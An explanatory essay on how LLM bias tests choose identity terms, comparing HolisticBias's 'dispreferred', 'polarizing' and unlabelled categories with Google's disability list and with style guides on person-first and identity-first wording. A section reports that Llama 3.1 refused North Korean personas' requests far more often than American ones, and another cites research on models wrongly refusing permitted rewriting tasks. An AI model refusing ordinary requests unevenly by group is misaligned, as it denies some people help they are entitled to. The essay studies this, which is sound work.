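# Can identity terms be authoritatively labelled dispreferred, polarizing or neutral in language-model bias research?

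## How bias tests use lists of identity terms

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer what a person types. The text contains its writers' prejudices, so a model may treat some groups worse than others, for example by responding with pity, insulting them or refusing their requests. Researchers call such systematic differences bias. To find it, many tests use a template, which is a sentence with a gap. Researchers fill the gap with words for different groups, such as "Deaf", "Latinx" or "with dyslexia", and compare what the model does each time. These words are called identity terms, or descriptors.

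Someone has to choose the identity terms that a bias test uses. The best-known list is in HolisticBias, a dataset that researchers at Meta released in 2022. They labelled some terms as ones that people in the groups described reject or dispute, and wrote that nobody should treat these labels as authoritative. Whether a better procedure could produce more authoritative labels depends partly on how the tests use the terms.

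### One template, several descriptors

A researcher can test a chatbot for bias by filling the template "I'm a [descriptor] dad" with terms such as "autistic", "middle-aged" and "Catholic", then comparing the replies. When the Meta researchers sent "I'm an autistic dad" to BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that the company had released in 2021, it answered "I'm sorry to hear that". This reply proves little on its own, since a clumsy chatbot might commiserate with everyone. It would be evidence of bias if the Catholic dad and the middle-aged dad got friendly small talk, because only the descriptor differs between the sentences. The example also shows that bias need not be hostile, since a filter for insults would not catch this reply. BlenderBot 2.0 is now an old system, and its answer doesn't show how current models behave.

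Researchers use templates to vary the identity and hold everything else constant, as *SocioEval* (2026), a recent test for bias about social class, explains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such tests counterfactual in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a survey of the field, but this control can be hard to maintain. One of their own examples compares "I am a Black woman" with "I am a White man", each followed by the same remark about a song. Race and gender both change, so a difference between the two results wouldn't show which word had caused it.

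Bias tests can compare how often a model refuses, as well as how it words its replies. For *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) built 60 prompts by combining two nationalities, American and North Korean, with six descriptions of mental health and five social situations, such as renting a room to the person. They put each prompt to three small open models in two versions. One of the models, Llama 3.1, refused in 43 of 60 cases when the person was North Korean and in 20 of 60 when the person was American. In another set of prompts, which asked what action to take over matters like housing assistance, it refused in 58 of 60 cases for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans. The other two models never refused, so the disparity in Llama 3.1 is weak evidence about models in general.

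Many audits discard refusals before scoring, which removes this difference from the results. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran seven scoring tools on all the replies, but none of the tools detected the problem. On one word-matching tool, the North Korean prompts even scored better than before, because a polite refusal contains no biased words.

A test can also measure bias without using a model's replies. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to sentences with and without a descriptor, such as "I was talking to a trans woman" and "I was talking to a woman". People tend to mention what strikes them as unusual and leave out what they take for granted, and the study tested whether models show the same pattern. The models showed signs of it, most strikingly in sentences about Asian women. The templates came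 from about 28,500 sentences of ordinary web text, which partly addresses the common criticism that sentences written for a test are less varied than real language.

Results from different bias tests are not directly comparable. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of gender bias about occupations on ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the tests found bias. The other two asked about stereotypes directly and detected almost none, because the models nearly always gave neutral answers such as "unknown" or "equal". The eight working tests ranked the models differently, with agreement of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no better than chance. Adding six weaker models to widen the differences did not improve agreement. The study included too few models to rule out slight agreement,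 but the researchers think it more likely that the tests measure different things than that they all measure the same thing badly.

They did not vary the word lists. But if a test's design affects its result this strongly, the words used to fill the gap deserve as much scrutiny as the scoring.

### Why choosing the words already classifies people

A model that reads only text can respond to a person's group only if the text indicates it. A first name may suggest gender or ethnicity, but disability and religion usually have to be named. To name a group, a researcher must decide which traits define it, how finely to divide it and what to call the people in it.

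Meta made a new list partly to include more specific identity terms. Earlier tests mostly used broad terms such as "Asian", according to the company's announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022). Such tests could find bias against Asian people in general but miss bias against Japanese people in particular.

Choosing what to call people is harder, because several words for the same group can carry different overtones. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez recognised this but used one descriptor per group to make the groups easier to compare. They chose lowercase "black", reasoning that people inside and outside the group had used that spelling for longer and that the models had probably seen it more often. This judgement about frequency doesn't establish which spelling Black readers would prefer. For disability, they took one phrase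 per category from those that Hutchinson and colleagues had listed as recommended in 2020, so the new dataset reflects an earlier team's view of acceptable wording. They also added "allosexual", a word for someone who is not asexual, because the design needed a contrast to "asexual", although most of the people it describes have probably never used it.

For disability, the choice of term also involves grammar. Person-first language names the person before the trait, as in "person with autism", while identity-first language puts the trait first, as in "autistic person". The earlier template yields two sentences about the same man, "I'm a dad with autism" and "I'm an autistic dad". If a model answers one warmly and the other with condolences, the difference must come from the wording and what the model has learned to associate with it, because the group is the same. Researchers whose list contains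 only one form cannot tell whether a model is reacting to autistic people or to the phrase.

### How Meta assembled HolisticBias

HolisticBias avoids some of these choices by being very large. It has 594 descriptors on 13 axes. Twelve axes cover ability, age, body type, characteristics, culture, gender and sex, nationality, political ideology, race and ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The thirteenth contains nonce words, invented terms that name no group and serve as a comparison. The researchers combined the descriptors with 30 nouns for people, such as "dad", and 26 templates that imitate remarks in a two-person conversation, which produced about 460,000 sentences.

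There are too many sentences to write by hand, and nobody has checked that each one makes sense. The rules for combining words produce some odd descriptions. *HolisticBiasEus*, a Basque adaptation from the HiTZ Center at the University of the Basque Country, gives the example of a 40-year-old child and notes that the original has the same weakness. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Meta, notes that templates extend easily to many groups, while sentences from real texts or paid writers can capture the stereotypes about a particular group more faithfully.

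The researchers first brainstormed terms for each axis. They then expanded the list automatically using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a series of numbers, calculated from the contexts in which it appears in large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. Looking up the nearest neighbours of "deaf" or "Catholic" is a quick way to find terms that a small team would not have thought of.

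The method is limited because closeness between terms reflects how people write, including when they are prejudiced, and doesn't show whether a term is acceptable to anyone. Esiobu and colleagues used neighbour searches for a different dataset and published the results. The neighbours of "muslim" included "mohammedans" and "jihadist", and those of "black" included "blacky". A search can produce candidates, but someone has to decide which of them are names for a group at all.

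For HolisticBias, the researchers did that work with more than two dozen contributors who had relevant expertise or lived experience. Meta AI describes the contributors as policy specialists, experts in fields such as civil rights and racial justice, and people of various ethnicities, religions, sexual orientations, genders and disabilities. They suggested new terms and commented on the existing ones. This was more consultation than copying an earlier list would involve, but the group was small for a dataset of nearly 600 terms across thirteen axes, of which ability is only one.

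Much of the list consists of terms people use to identify themselves, as the announcement says, but the researchers also kept words that have gone out of favour, such as "handicapped". They included these words without endorsing them, because the dataset is meant to test how models respond to the language people actually use, and people still say "handicapped". Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a "handicapped" brother should get as decent an answer as someone who writes "disabled", and researchers who tested only approved terms would not find out if the answers differed.

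The researchers left out slurs. A slur expresses contempt as well as naming a group, so a hostile or evasive reply to it could be a reaction to the contempt. But the line between an outdated word and an insult is not sharp, and two members of the same group may draw it in different places. To leave slurs out, the researchers had to judge how offensive each candidate was before anyone labelled the remaining words.

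The researchers called the dataset "living" because they expected to add to it and correct it, and they invited outsiders to propose terms. It had changed by 2023, when Esiobu and colleagues used more than 700 terms from version 1.1. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), which extends the approach to 50 languages, reports over 472,000 English sentences for the original. Two papers that report results "on HolisticBias" may therefore have used different terms.

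### Where the list is in use today

Testing language models for bias has become routine. Anthropic, for instance, included bias among the evaluations it reported in July 2026 for its model Claude Opus 5. The HolisticBias list is still used although the 2022 chatbots it was made for are gone, largely because other researchers can reuse its words for new purposes. Esiobu and colleagues took an older test of 60 prompts, such as "The woman worked as", and replaced the people in them with phrases from HolisticBias, such as "the Catholic grandmother", which produced 214,460 prompts. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) used 514 of the descriptors as the English starting point for translation. The HiTZ Center dropped "redneck" as irrelevant to Basque society and added "abertzale", a word for a Basque nationalist.

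Papers from 2026 still use HolisticBias as a standard resource. *RobustDebias* (2026), which presents a method for training bias out of models, uses it because of its "popularity in LLM evaluation". *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses it alongside other established tests to check whether a technique for protecting personal data during training also changes a model's bias.

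Both of these papers use only part of the list. The one on privacy compares male with female and White with Black, and *RobustDebias* reports on gender, race and religion. Their headline results don't cover disability terms, which are especially often disputed. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) makes wider use of the scheme. It examines cases in which models wrongly refuse to rewrite hateful text in harmless language, and sorts them by the 13 HolisticBias axes to see which groups the refusals affect most. The study uses the classification built around the terms to analyze texts that other people wrote, rather than using the terms to prompt a model.

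## What the three labels mean, and where two published lists disagree

Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) introduced the HolisticBias dataset and its labels in *I'm sorry to hear that*. They marked a term "dispreferred" if it was in common use but reviewers with lived experience of it rejected it, and "polarizing/debated" if reviewers reported that it divided opinion. The paper has no fuller definition of either label, so readers have to infer the rest from ordinary usage and from how the researchers applied them.

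### Definitions

People disprefer a word when they would rather hear a different one. A complete label would therefore identify the word, the people who judged it and the wording they prefer. The label on "wheelchair-bound" is nearly complete, because the reviewers rejected that term and let "who uses a wheelchair" stand, which is presumably the wording they prefer. The label on "Arabic" is less complete. It is the only dispreferred term on the race and ethnicity axis, probably because English speakers use "Arabic" for the language and "Arab" for the people. But "Arab" is not on the list, so readers don't learn what to write instead.

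People may prefer a word to one alternative but not to another, and a label on a single word can't show that order of preference. According to the 2021 text of the National Center on Disability and Journalism's *Disability Language Style Guide*, a US reference for reporters, some people find "differently abled" condescending, while others prefer it to "disabled" because they take "dis" to mean "not". The center itself recommends "person with a disability" over "differently abled".

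A word is "polarizing" when some members of the group it describes accept it and others reject it, whereas "dispreferred" means there is a judgement against it. HolisticBias combines "polarizing" with "debated" in a single label. "Debated" is weaker, since people can argue about a word without dividing into camps, so readers can't tell from the label which situation the reviewers had in mind.

Smith and colleagues summarize the third option in HolisticBias as "neither", not "neutral", and their table lists those terms under "Reviewed, not labeled". This is a weaker claim than neutrality, because it means only that reviewers considered the word and didn't label it. That could be because the whole group likes the word, because nobody minds it, or because the researchers didn't reach the people who would have objected.

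Style guides do use "neutral", but to mean wording that states a fact without pity or praise. George Mason University (2023), for example, recommends "a wheelchair-user" as neutral language in place of "wheelchair bound". A phrase can be neutral in this sense and still be unwelcome. "Person with autism" states a fact, but many autistic people dislike it.

Averaging opinions cannot separate neutral words from polarizing ones, as an example with invented ratings shows. Suppose that three groups of ten people each rate a word as a label for themselves, from -2 (strongly reject) to +2 (strongly favour).

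| Opinion in the group | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | ten ratings of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly split | five of -2, five of +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mildly opposed | ten ratings of -1 | -1 | 0 |

The indifferent group and the split group have the same mean, because five ratings of -2 and five of +2 add up to zero. But nobody in the indifferent group minds the word, while half of the split group detests it. The groups differ in standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings typically lie from the mean. In the split group it is 2, because every rating is 2 points from the mean. A researcher who called every word with a mean near zero "neutral" would put both words in the same class.

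An average can also hide a minority's view. If eight people rate a word +1 and two rate it -2, the mean is +0.4, which looks mildly favourable although a fifth of the group strongly rejects the word. Somebody has to choose the cut-off at which such a word counts as polarizing. Smith and colleagues do not give one, and they report feedback from reviewers instead of ratings, so there is no spread to calculate.

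"Dispreferred" also differs from the harsher terms "offensive", "outdated" and "pejorative". An offensive word hurts or angers people, but the HolisticBias reviewers rejected even "glasses-wearing", which is unlikely to wound anyone. An outdated word was once acceptable, as "handicapped" was. "Neurodivergent" is also dispreferred on the list, but it is hardly outdated, since it belongs to a vocabulary that began with "neurodiversity" in the late 1990s. A pejorative word, such as "trailer trash", expresses a low opinion of the people it names. The researchers left out outright slurs, the extreme case, partly because developers can block them with other tools.

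### Which terms carry a label

Reviewers examined 144 of the 594 entries in the published table, or about a quarter. They are spread over four of the thirteen axes.

| Axis | Reviewed, not labelled | Dispreferred | Polarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Body type | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| Nationality | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Race and ethnicity | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| The other nine axes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
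| Total | 95 | 44 | 5 |

The remaining 450 entries are unmarked because nobody reviewed them for this purpose. They include "homosexual" and "transsexual", since the review did not cover the axes for sexual orientation or for gender and sex. These entries are easy to confuse with terms like "disabled", which reviewers considered and left unmarked. The gap is also easy to overlook because people from LGBTQ+ communities did comment on the word list as a whole.

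Treating a missing label as approval would put "hermaphrodite" on the same footing as "blind". "Junkie", "redneck" and "trailer trash" are also unlabelled, although Smith and colleagues call "trailer trash" derogatory in discussing their results. The table is also inconsistent, with "who is visually impaired" labelled dispreferred on the ability axis but "visually impaired" left unreviewed among the body types.

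The researchers warn that the labels "cannot be taken as authoritative". This applies to "neither" as well as to "dispreferred" and "polarizing", so they were not vouching for the unmarked terms. They explain in an appendix that the experts will always disagree about some terms, that the judgements may be subjective, and that a word's acceptability can depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group. They also restricted the list to US English. The appendix does not record how many people reviewed each term, how their opinions divided or what wording they would have preferred.

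Those missing numbers matter most for the ability axis, where reviewers marked 33 terms as dispreferred and none as polarizing. People with disabilities disagree about several of those terms, as the next examples show, so the lack of polarizing labels is surprising. One possible explanation is that the panel was small. A single reviewer who reports only a personal view cannot reveal a split, and three people picked at random from a group evenly split over a word will all give the same answer a quarter of the time (one chance in eight that all accept it, and one in eight that all reject it).

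### Hard cases

Some pairs of phrases describe the same person but are labelled differently. The reviewers seem to have favoured person-first language for dyslexia, since "dyslexic" is dispreferred and "with dyslexia" is not, but they made the opposite choice for autism, where "with autism" is dispreferred and "autistic" is not. "Aphasic" and "low-vision" follow the pattern of dyslexia, while "with blindness" follows that of autism. The reviewers evidently judged each term separately, so a researcher could not reproduce their labels from a general rule about word order.

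Organisations that apply a general rule reach different results. The United Nations Office at Geneva's *Disability-Inclusive Language Guidelines* (2021), written for its staff, recommend "person with" followed by the type of impairment. For dyslexia, this agrees with HolisticBias, and the guidelines give "dyslexic" as an example of labelling people by a diagnosis. For autism, it produces "person with autism", which the HolisticBias reviewers rejected. The guidelines allow exceptions for blind, deaf and deafblind people but do not mention one for autistic people.

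The National Center on Disability and Journalism notes that some people prefer "dyslexic" and others "a person with dyslexia". It describes a similar disagreement over "autistic", which many people favour. If this is right, "polarizing" would describe "dyslexic" and "with autism" better than "dispreferred". The reviewers may still have reported their own preferences accurately.

The lists conflict more sharply over words for amputation. HolisticBias lists "who is an amputee" as reviewed and unmarked, and "with an amputation" as dispreferred. The journalism center considers "someone with an amputation" generally acceptable but warns that "amputee" may offend and is often inaccurate, because some people were born with a limb difference and never had an amputation. The objection about accuracy would hold even if everyone liked the word.

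It is harder to explain why the reviewers marked "neurodivergent" and "neurotypical" as dispreferred. The first describes people whose brains work differently from what is considered typical, including people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, and the second describes everyone else. The reviewers also marked "neuroatypical", "neurodiverse" and "non-neurotypical" as dispreferred, which leaves no general term for either group unmarked. Perhaps they wanted speakers to name the specific condition, but that would not replace "neurotypical", which describes people without such conditions.

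Other organisations recommend the same words. The UK government's *Inclusive language*, updated in June 2026, advises writers to use "neurodivergent" for an individual and "neurodiverse" for a varied group. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, also writes "neurodivergent people", and The Chicago School, a US university, recommends both "neurodivergent" and "neurotypical". HolisticBias appeared in 2022, so opinion may have moved. The journalism center had already recorded a dispute in 2021, when autistic self-advocates tended to embrace the idea of neurodiversity and the families of autistic people who also have intellectual disabilities used it less often. That again sounds more like a polarizing term than a dispreferred one.

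Only five terms on the list are labelled polarizing. Three describe hair ("dreadlocked", "frizzy-haired" and "kinky-haired"), and the others are "Latinx" and "Latine", alternatives to "Latino" and "Latina" that do not specify a gender. A researcher who dropped the polarizing terms would have no exact substitute for "Latinx". HolisticBias combines "Latina" only with female nouns and "Latino" only with male ones, so for a noun such as "parent" the unmarked choices are "Hispanic" and "Latin American", which are not exact synonyms.

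A writer could also find "Latinx" in guidance that doesn't mention any dispute over the term. Many researchers follow the American Psychological Association (APA) style manual. Western Michigan University's summary, *APA 7 Bias Free Language Guidelines* (2025), includes "Latinx" among its examples of ethnic terms to capitalise. This advice is about capital letters, so it doesn't conflict with the HolisticBias label, but a reader could easily take the term's inclusion as a recommendation.

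### A second list, from three American guidelines

Two years before HolisticBias, a team at Google sorted disability phrases into two classes for *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), a study of how language software scores sentences that mention disability. The team consulted guidelines rather than recruiting reviewers. The guidelines came from three US organisations: the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group; SIGACCESS, an association of accessible-computing researchers; and the ADA National Network, which advises on the Americans with Disabilities Act. The documents they cite date from 2005 to 2018.

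The result was 22 recommended and 34 non-recommended phrases for people with disabilities, plus one of each for people without disabilities. "Non-recommended" is broader than "dispreferred" because it includes both mild expressions such as "a person with sight problems" and words that HolisticBias would exclude as slurs. It also depends on whether an organisation advises against a phrase, rather than on what members of the group think. The researchers called their two-way split "only the coarsest-grained view" of complicated social norms and wanted more input from the affected communities before attempting finer distinctions. They do not explain how they handled phrases on which the three guidelines differed.

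Fourteen terms appear on both lists in nearly the same form.

| HolisticBias term | Status there | Phrase in Hutchinson and colleagues | Status there | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | not labelled | a deaf person | recommended | yes |
| who is deaf | dispreferred | a person who is deaf | recommended | **no** |
| blind | not labelled | a blind person | recommended | yes |
| with a disability | not labelled | a person with a disability | recommended | yes |
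| wheelchair-user | dispreferred | a wheelchair user | recommended | **no** |
| with dyslexia | not labelled | a person with dyslexia | recommended | yes |
| who is a little person | not labelled | a little person | recommended | yes |
| disabled | not labelled | a disabled person | non-recommended | **no** |
| differently abled | dispreferred | a differently abled person | non-recommended | yes |
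| who is confined to a wheelchair | dispreferred | a person confined to a wheelchair | non-recommended | yes |
| wheelchair-bound | dispreferred | a wheelchair-bound person | non-recommended | yes |
| handicapped | dispreferred | a handicapped person | non-recommended | yes |
| paraplegic | dispreferred | a paraplegic | non-recommended | yes |
| quadriplegic | dispreferred | a quadriplegic | non-recommended | yes |

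The lists agree on 11 of the 14 terms, or 79%. Some agreement would occur by chance, because each list has only two classes here. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. It is 0 when two lists agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

The calculation starts from how often each list uses each class. HolisticBias leaves 6 of the 14 terms unlabelled and marks 8 as dispreferred, while Hutchinson and colleagues recommend 7 and advise against 7. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would be favourable in 6/14 × 7/14 = 0.21 of cases and both unfavourable in 8/14 × 7/14 = 0.29. Expected agreement is the sum of these, 0.50. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

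(0.79 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50) = 0.57

Agreement between the lists is therefore a little over halfway between chance and complete agreement. But with so few terms, the figure depends heavily on which phrases count as the same. HolisticBias uses "paraplegic" and "quadriplegic" before a noun, as in "a paraplegic veteran", whereas Hutchinson and colleagues tested them as nouns, as in "a paraplegic", which many people find more reductive. Without these two terms, kappa falls to 0.50.

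The table also leaves out a near match. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend "a short-statured person", which has two possible counterparts in HolisticBias, "who's of short stature" (not labelled) and "small-stature" (dispreferred). Adding the first as a fifteenth pair raises kappa to 0.60, and adding the second instead lowers it to 0.47.

The comparison may overstate agreement because it treats "reviewed, not labelled" as equivalent to "recommended", although reviewers who let a word pass have not necessarily endorsed it. It may also understate agreement because HolisticBias contains no outright slurs, on which the lists would almost certainly have agreed. The three conflicts are therefore more informative than the exact value of kappa. In each, one research team would treat as acceptable a phrase that the other had marked as a problem.

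### The three conflicts in current style guides

"Wheelchair user" is the easiest term to settle. The UK government, UN Geneva, George Mason University and The Chicago School all recommend it, and of these sources only HolisticBias marks it as a problem. Reviewers may have objected only to the grammar, because HolisticBias puts the term before a noun, which produces clumsy phrases like "a wheelchair-user grandmother". They did not object to "who uses a wheelchair", which conveys the same information in a natural order.

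A result from the same paper fits this explanation. Smith and colleagues measured how predictable descriptors were to GPT-2, an early language model, in sentences beginning "I love", and "wheelchair-user" was among the least predictable terms for ability. This shows only that the construction is rare, not what the reviewers were thinking. But if the explanation is right, the label applies to the hyphenated modifier and isn't evidence about the ordinary noun.

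Advice on "a person who is deaf" is more mixed. UN Geneva accepts both this phrase and "deaf person". APA style permits either word order, or a mixture, unless the writer knows that a group clearly prefers one. WMU contrasts "person who is deaf" with a form that puts deafness first. The journalism center recommends "deaf" or "hard of hearing", suggests asking people which order they use, and notes that the National Association of the Deaf supports identity-first language. The center itself uses "a person who is deaf or hard of hearing" in its entry on cochlear implants.

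HolisticBias labels "who is deaf" but not "Deaf", probably because its reviewers objected to the longer phrasing. They might instead have been accepting a cultural name and rejecting a medical description, since many people write "Deaf" for a community with its own culture and sign language and "deaf" for the physical condition. But this is less likely, because the reviewers also marked "who is hard of hearing" as dispreferred and left "hard-of-hearing" unlabelled, and those terms don't differ in capitalization. The UK government, by contrast, recommends "people who are hard of hearing".

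Smith and colleagues also sometimes converted descriptors to lowercase to make their results more robust, so a model could be shown "deaf" when the reviewers had assessed "Deaf". The reviewers' verdict on one spelling may not apply to the other. Style authorities disagree on the spelling. The journalism center capitalises the word when it refers to the community, while UN Geneva and the Associated Press, whose rules many American newspapers follow, always use lowercase.

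The guides contradict each other on "disabled person". The UK government recommends "disabled person" and "disabled people". The United Nations' *Disability-Inclusive Communications Guidelines* (2021), which apply to staff throughout the organisation, list "disabled person" as a term to avoid, alongside "handicapped". UN Geneva does the same, but acknowledges that some countries prefer the term and tells staff to keep it when they refer to those countries' laws and institutions. The South Australian government's *Appropriate words*, published by Inclusive SA, recommends "people with disability" and advises against "non-disabled", which the UK government offers in place of "able-bodied".

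American advice has become more permissive. *Person-first and identity-first language* (2015), an article in *American Psychologist*, describes the APA as an advocate of person-first language and argues that psychologists should also use identity-first language. The APA's current style allows both. The journalism center stopped recommending person-first language by default in September 2021, after many people with disabilities objected. Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, reported that the center now acknowledges that many people in the disability community prefer wording such as "disabled person". The Associated Press still defaults to person-first language for groups, and for individuals whose preference a reporter cannot learn.

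Hutchinson and colleagues worked from guidelines that predate the center's change, so part of their disagreement with HolisticBias may come from when the two teams compiled their lists. Date cannot explain all of it, because the United Nations advised against "disabled person" in 2021 and UN Geneva still directs staff to that advice in 2026. Grammatical form also matters. Hutchinson and colleagues put "the disabled" and "a disabled person" in the same non-recommended class, whereas the UK government rejects the first and recommends the second. HolisticBias uses "disabled" only as an adjective, so its reviewers had no reason to consider "the disabled".

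Some terms on which the two lists agree are also disputed. Both lists accept "little person", as does the United Nations. But the journalism center reports that people inside and outside Little People of America, the main US organisation for people of short stature, disagree about whether the term is appropriate. The Associated Press prefers "dwarf" for people with a medical or genetic condition that causes short stature, while the UK government advises writers to avoid "dwarf" and use "someone with restricted growth or short stature".

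Researchers also can't resolve these disputes by counting guides, because the guides are not independent. The table of terms in the United Nations guidelines is UN Geneva's earlier table with a few additions. George Mason University adapted its entry from other organisations' guides. The Chicago School explains its advice on "amputee" in almost the same words as the journalism center, and the two share a sentence on the autism debate. Several matching recommendations may therefore come from one group's judgement about a word.

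## Person-first and identity-first wording

Several of the conflicts between published lists are about word order. Supporters of each order give reasons, some of them testable, and researchers have asked several thousand disabled people which they prefer. Autistic adults in English-speaking countries clearly favour identity-first language. For most other conditions, the preference is weaker, reversed or unknown.

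### The case for person-first language

People who favour "person with autism" believe that no single trait should define someone, and that naming a condition first gives it too much weight. In *Exploring an e-learning community’s response to the language and terminology use* (2021), Lei, Jones and Brosnan trace the wording to the disability rights movement of the 1970s, and especially to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities who campaigned on their own behalf. In *Should I Say “Disabled People” or “People with Disabilities”?* (2022), a survey of disabled people, Sharif, McCall and Bolante quote a woman with a mobility disability who dislikes it when "disabled" is the first thing someone learns about her, and says her disability is "not one of the most interesting things about me".

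Critics can accept this premise and still say "autistic person", because an adjective doesn't normally define the person it describes. Calling a man "a Catholic dad" doesn't imply that he is nothing but a Catholic.

Supporters also assume that listeners who hear "person" first will think of an individual before a stereotype, and will therefore judge that individual less harshly. Schumann and Zohny (2025), in *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, mention a related reason, that separating the person from the trait suggests the trait can change. This makes good sense for addiction, because "person with an addiction" leaves room for recovery in a way that "addict" does not. It makes much less sense for autism, which is lifelong, and many autistic people resent the suggestion that they ought to change.

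The autism advocate Lydia X. Z. Brown, quoted in *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community* (Bosman and Thijs, 2023), objects to using person-first wording as a reminder that disabled people are people. Brown argues that anyone who needs the reminder did not believe this in the first place. That may be true of some listeners, but the reminder could still work on them, and only experiments can show whether it does.

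### The case for identity-first language

The opposing argument starts from the premise that some traits are part of the person. Jim Sinclair, an autistic campaigner, wrote in the essay *Don't Mourn for Us* that nobody can separate autism from the person, and that anyone who managed it would be left with somebody else. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* quotes the essay and links this idea to the phrase "autistic person". The argument also holds that "with autism" presents the condition as separable and, since people mostly want to be separated from bad things, implies that autism is bad.

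Sinclair's premise fits some conditions better than others. One of Sharif and colleagues' respondents, who is autistic and has anxiety and ADHD, wants identity-first language for her autism, which she does not regard as a condition, and person-first language for the other two. Not all autistic people accept the premise, either. The Conversation's *Watch your language when talking about autism*, an article about a British survey, reports that people who saw autism as one trait among many tended to choose person-first language, while those who saw it as central to identity chose "autistic". The disagreement over wording is therefore partly about what autism is in a particular person's life, and two autistic people can answer that differently without either being wrong.

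The premise about separation is weaker as a claim about grammar. English speakers also say "a woman with talent", which isn't heard as an insult. If "with" implies something bad, the implication must come from the words it usually appears with in this construction, and there is some evidence about that usage. Schumann and Zohny report a 2017 finding by the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher that scholars used person-first language more often for children with disabilities than for children without them, and more often for the more stigmatised traits. Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022), in *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, add that English usually puts welcome attributes before the noun, as in "beautiful people" rather than "people with beauty".

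Gernsbacher's finding undermines the claim that person-first language treats everyone alike. Readers who see the person-first form mainly next to stigmatised conditions could also come to read it as a sign of stigma, but her finding doesn't establish that they do. Writers may take the most care over conditions that the public judges most harshly, in which case the stigma explains the wording rather than resulting from it.

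Some people use both person-first and identity-first wording on principle. In the social model of disability, which British activists developed, people have impairments, and society disables them by failing to provide things like ramps. Pearson, Grant and colleagues (2026), in *‘It’s like calling short people vertically challenged’*, explain that followers of this model say "disabled people" for the group but "people with dyslexia" for a particular impairment. A reviewer who thinks this way would accept "disabled" and reject "dyslexic". The HolisticBias reviewers did the same, although they may have had other reasons.

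Botha, Hanlon and Williams (2021), in *Does Language Matter?*, argue, without relying on grammar, that autistic people's autonomy and right to self-determination should decide which wording is used. If so, surveys of autistic people are the most relevant evidence, although a majority preference may not bind those who disagree with it. Botha and colleagues also make a claim about how wording affects other people, arguing that it contributes to stigma, dehumanisation and violence.

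### Experiments on wording and stigma

For *The Power of Language and Labels* (2016), Granello and Gibbs gave a tolerance questionnaire to 221 college students, 211 other adults, and 269 professional counsellors and counselling students. Half of each sample read the phrase "the mentally ill" and the other half read "people with mental illnesses". According to PsyPost's *Why you should never use the term the mentally ill*, one item was that the group "should be isolated from the community". People who read "the mentally ill" expressed less tolerance in all three samples. The difference was largest among the counsellors, so professional training evidently did not prevent the effect. The Conversation's *Labeling people as the mentally ill increases stigma* describes the effects as medium to large.

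Schumann and Zohny review experiments on other groups, which have produced less uniform results. People showed more negative automatic associations with "substance abuser" than with "person with substance use disorder", by 0.39 standard deviations. They also had less sympathy for "addicts" than for "people with addiction", by 0.61. In a study of crime, person-first language slightly lowered the perceived risk that violent offenders would reoffend but made no difference for people convicted of property or drug offences. An experiment by St. Louis compared twelve pairs of terms and found a benefit for only two, "person with leprosy" over "leper" and "person with psychosis" over "psychotic".

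Schumann and Zohny then ran their own experiment on British adults as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They analysed answers from 522 people, each of whom rated one group on five-point scales. The group was described as "the physically disabled", "people with a physical disability", "violent criminals", "people who have committed a violent crime" or, for comparison, "most people".

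For violent crime, person-first language lowered the average score for fear, disgust and similar feelings from 4.25 to 3.86, and made participants somewhat less reluctant to have contact with the group. For physical disability it did not help, and on two measures it did slightly worse. Participants credited "people with a physical disability" with fewer good qualities than "the physically disabled" (3.49 against 3.79) and scored slightly higher on a measure of dehumanisation (2.38 against 2.21). The difference in dehumanisation is weak evidence, because its p-value of 0.029 is above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had used to plan a study with five outcomes. Negative feelings towards disabled people were also already close to the bottom of the scale, at about 1.2, so better wording could not have reduced them much.

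Many participants did not remember the wording they had read. Of 136 people who answered questions about "people who have committed a violent crime", 47 later recalled the group as "violent criminals". Schumann and Zohny excluded everyone who misremembered, which could have left unusually attentive readers in some groups. However, a less strict analysis of 673 people gave largely the same results.

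Almost all of these comparisons are weak evidence about "autistic person" because the wording that did worse was a noun, such as "leper" or "addict", or an adjective used as one, such as "the mentally ill". Several of the nouns, such as "abuser", also imply blame. None of the reported benefits came from replacing an adjective before "person" with a phrase after it. The experiments therefore give a reason to avoid "the mentally ill" but very little reason to prefer "person with autism" to "autistic person". The choice of noun can also matter. *Mental Illness, Problem, Disorder, Distress* varied the name for mental illness but not the word order, and found similar levels of stigma for four of the five versions and more for the fifth.

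### What autistic adults prefer

The most quoted figure comes from Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman's *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language in a US sample* (2023), which asked 299 autistic adults how they preferred to identify themselves. Of these, 87% chose identity-first terms. Disability Scoop's *‘Autistic’ Or ‘Person With Autism’?* (2022) quotes the researchers as finding "a clear preference for ‘I am autistic’". That sentence has no noun for the person, so preferring it isn't quite the same as preferring "autistic person".

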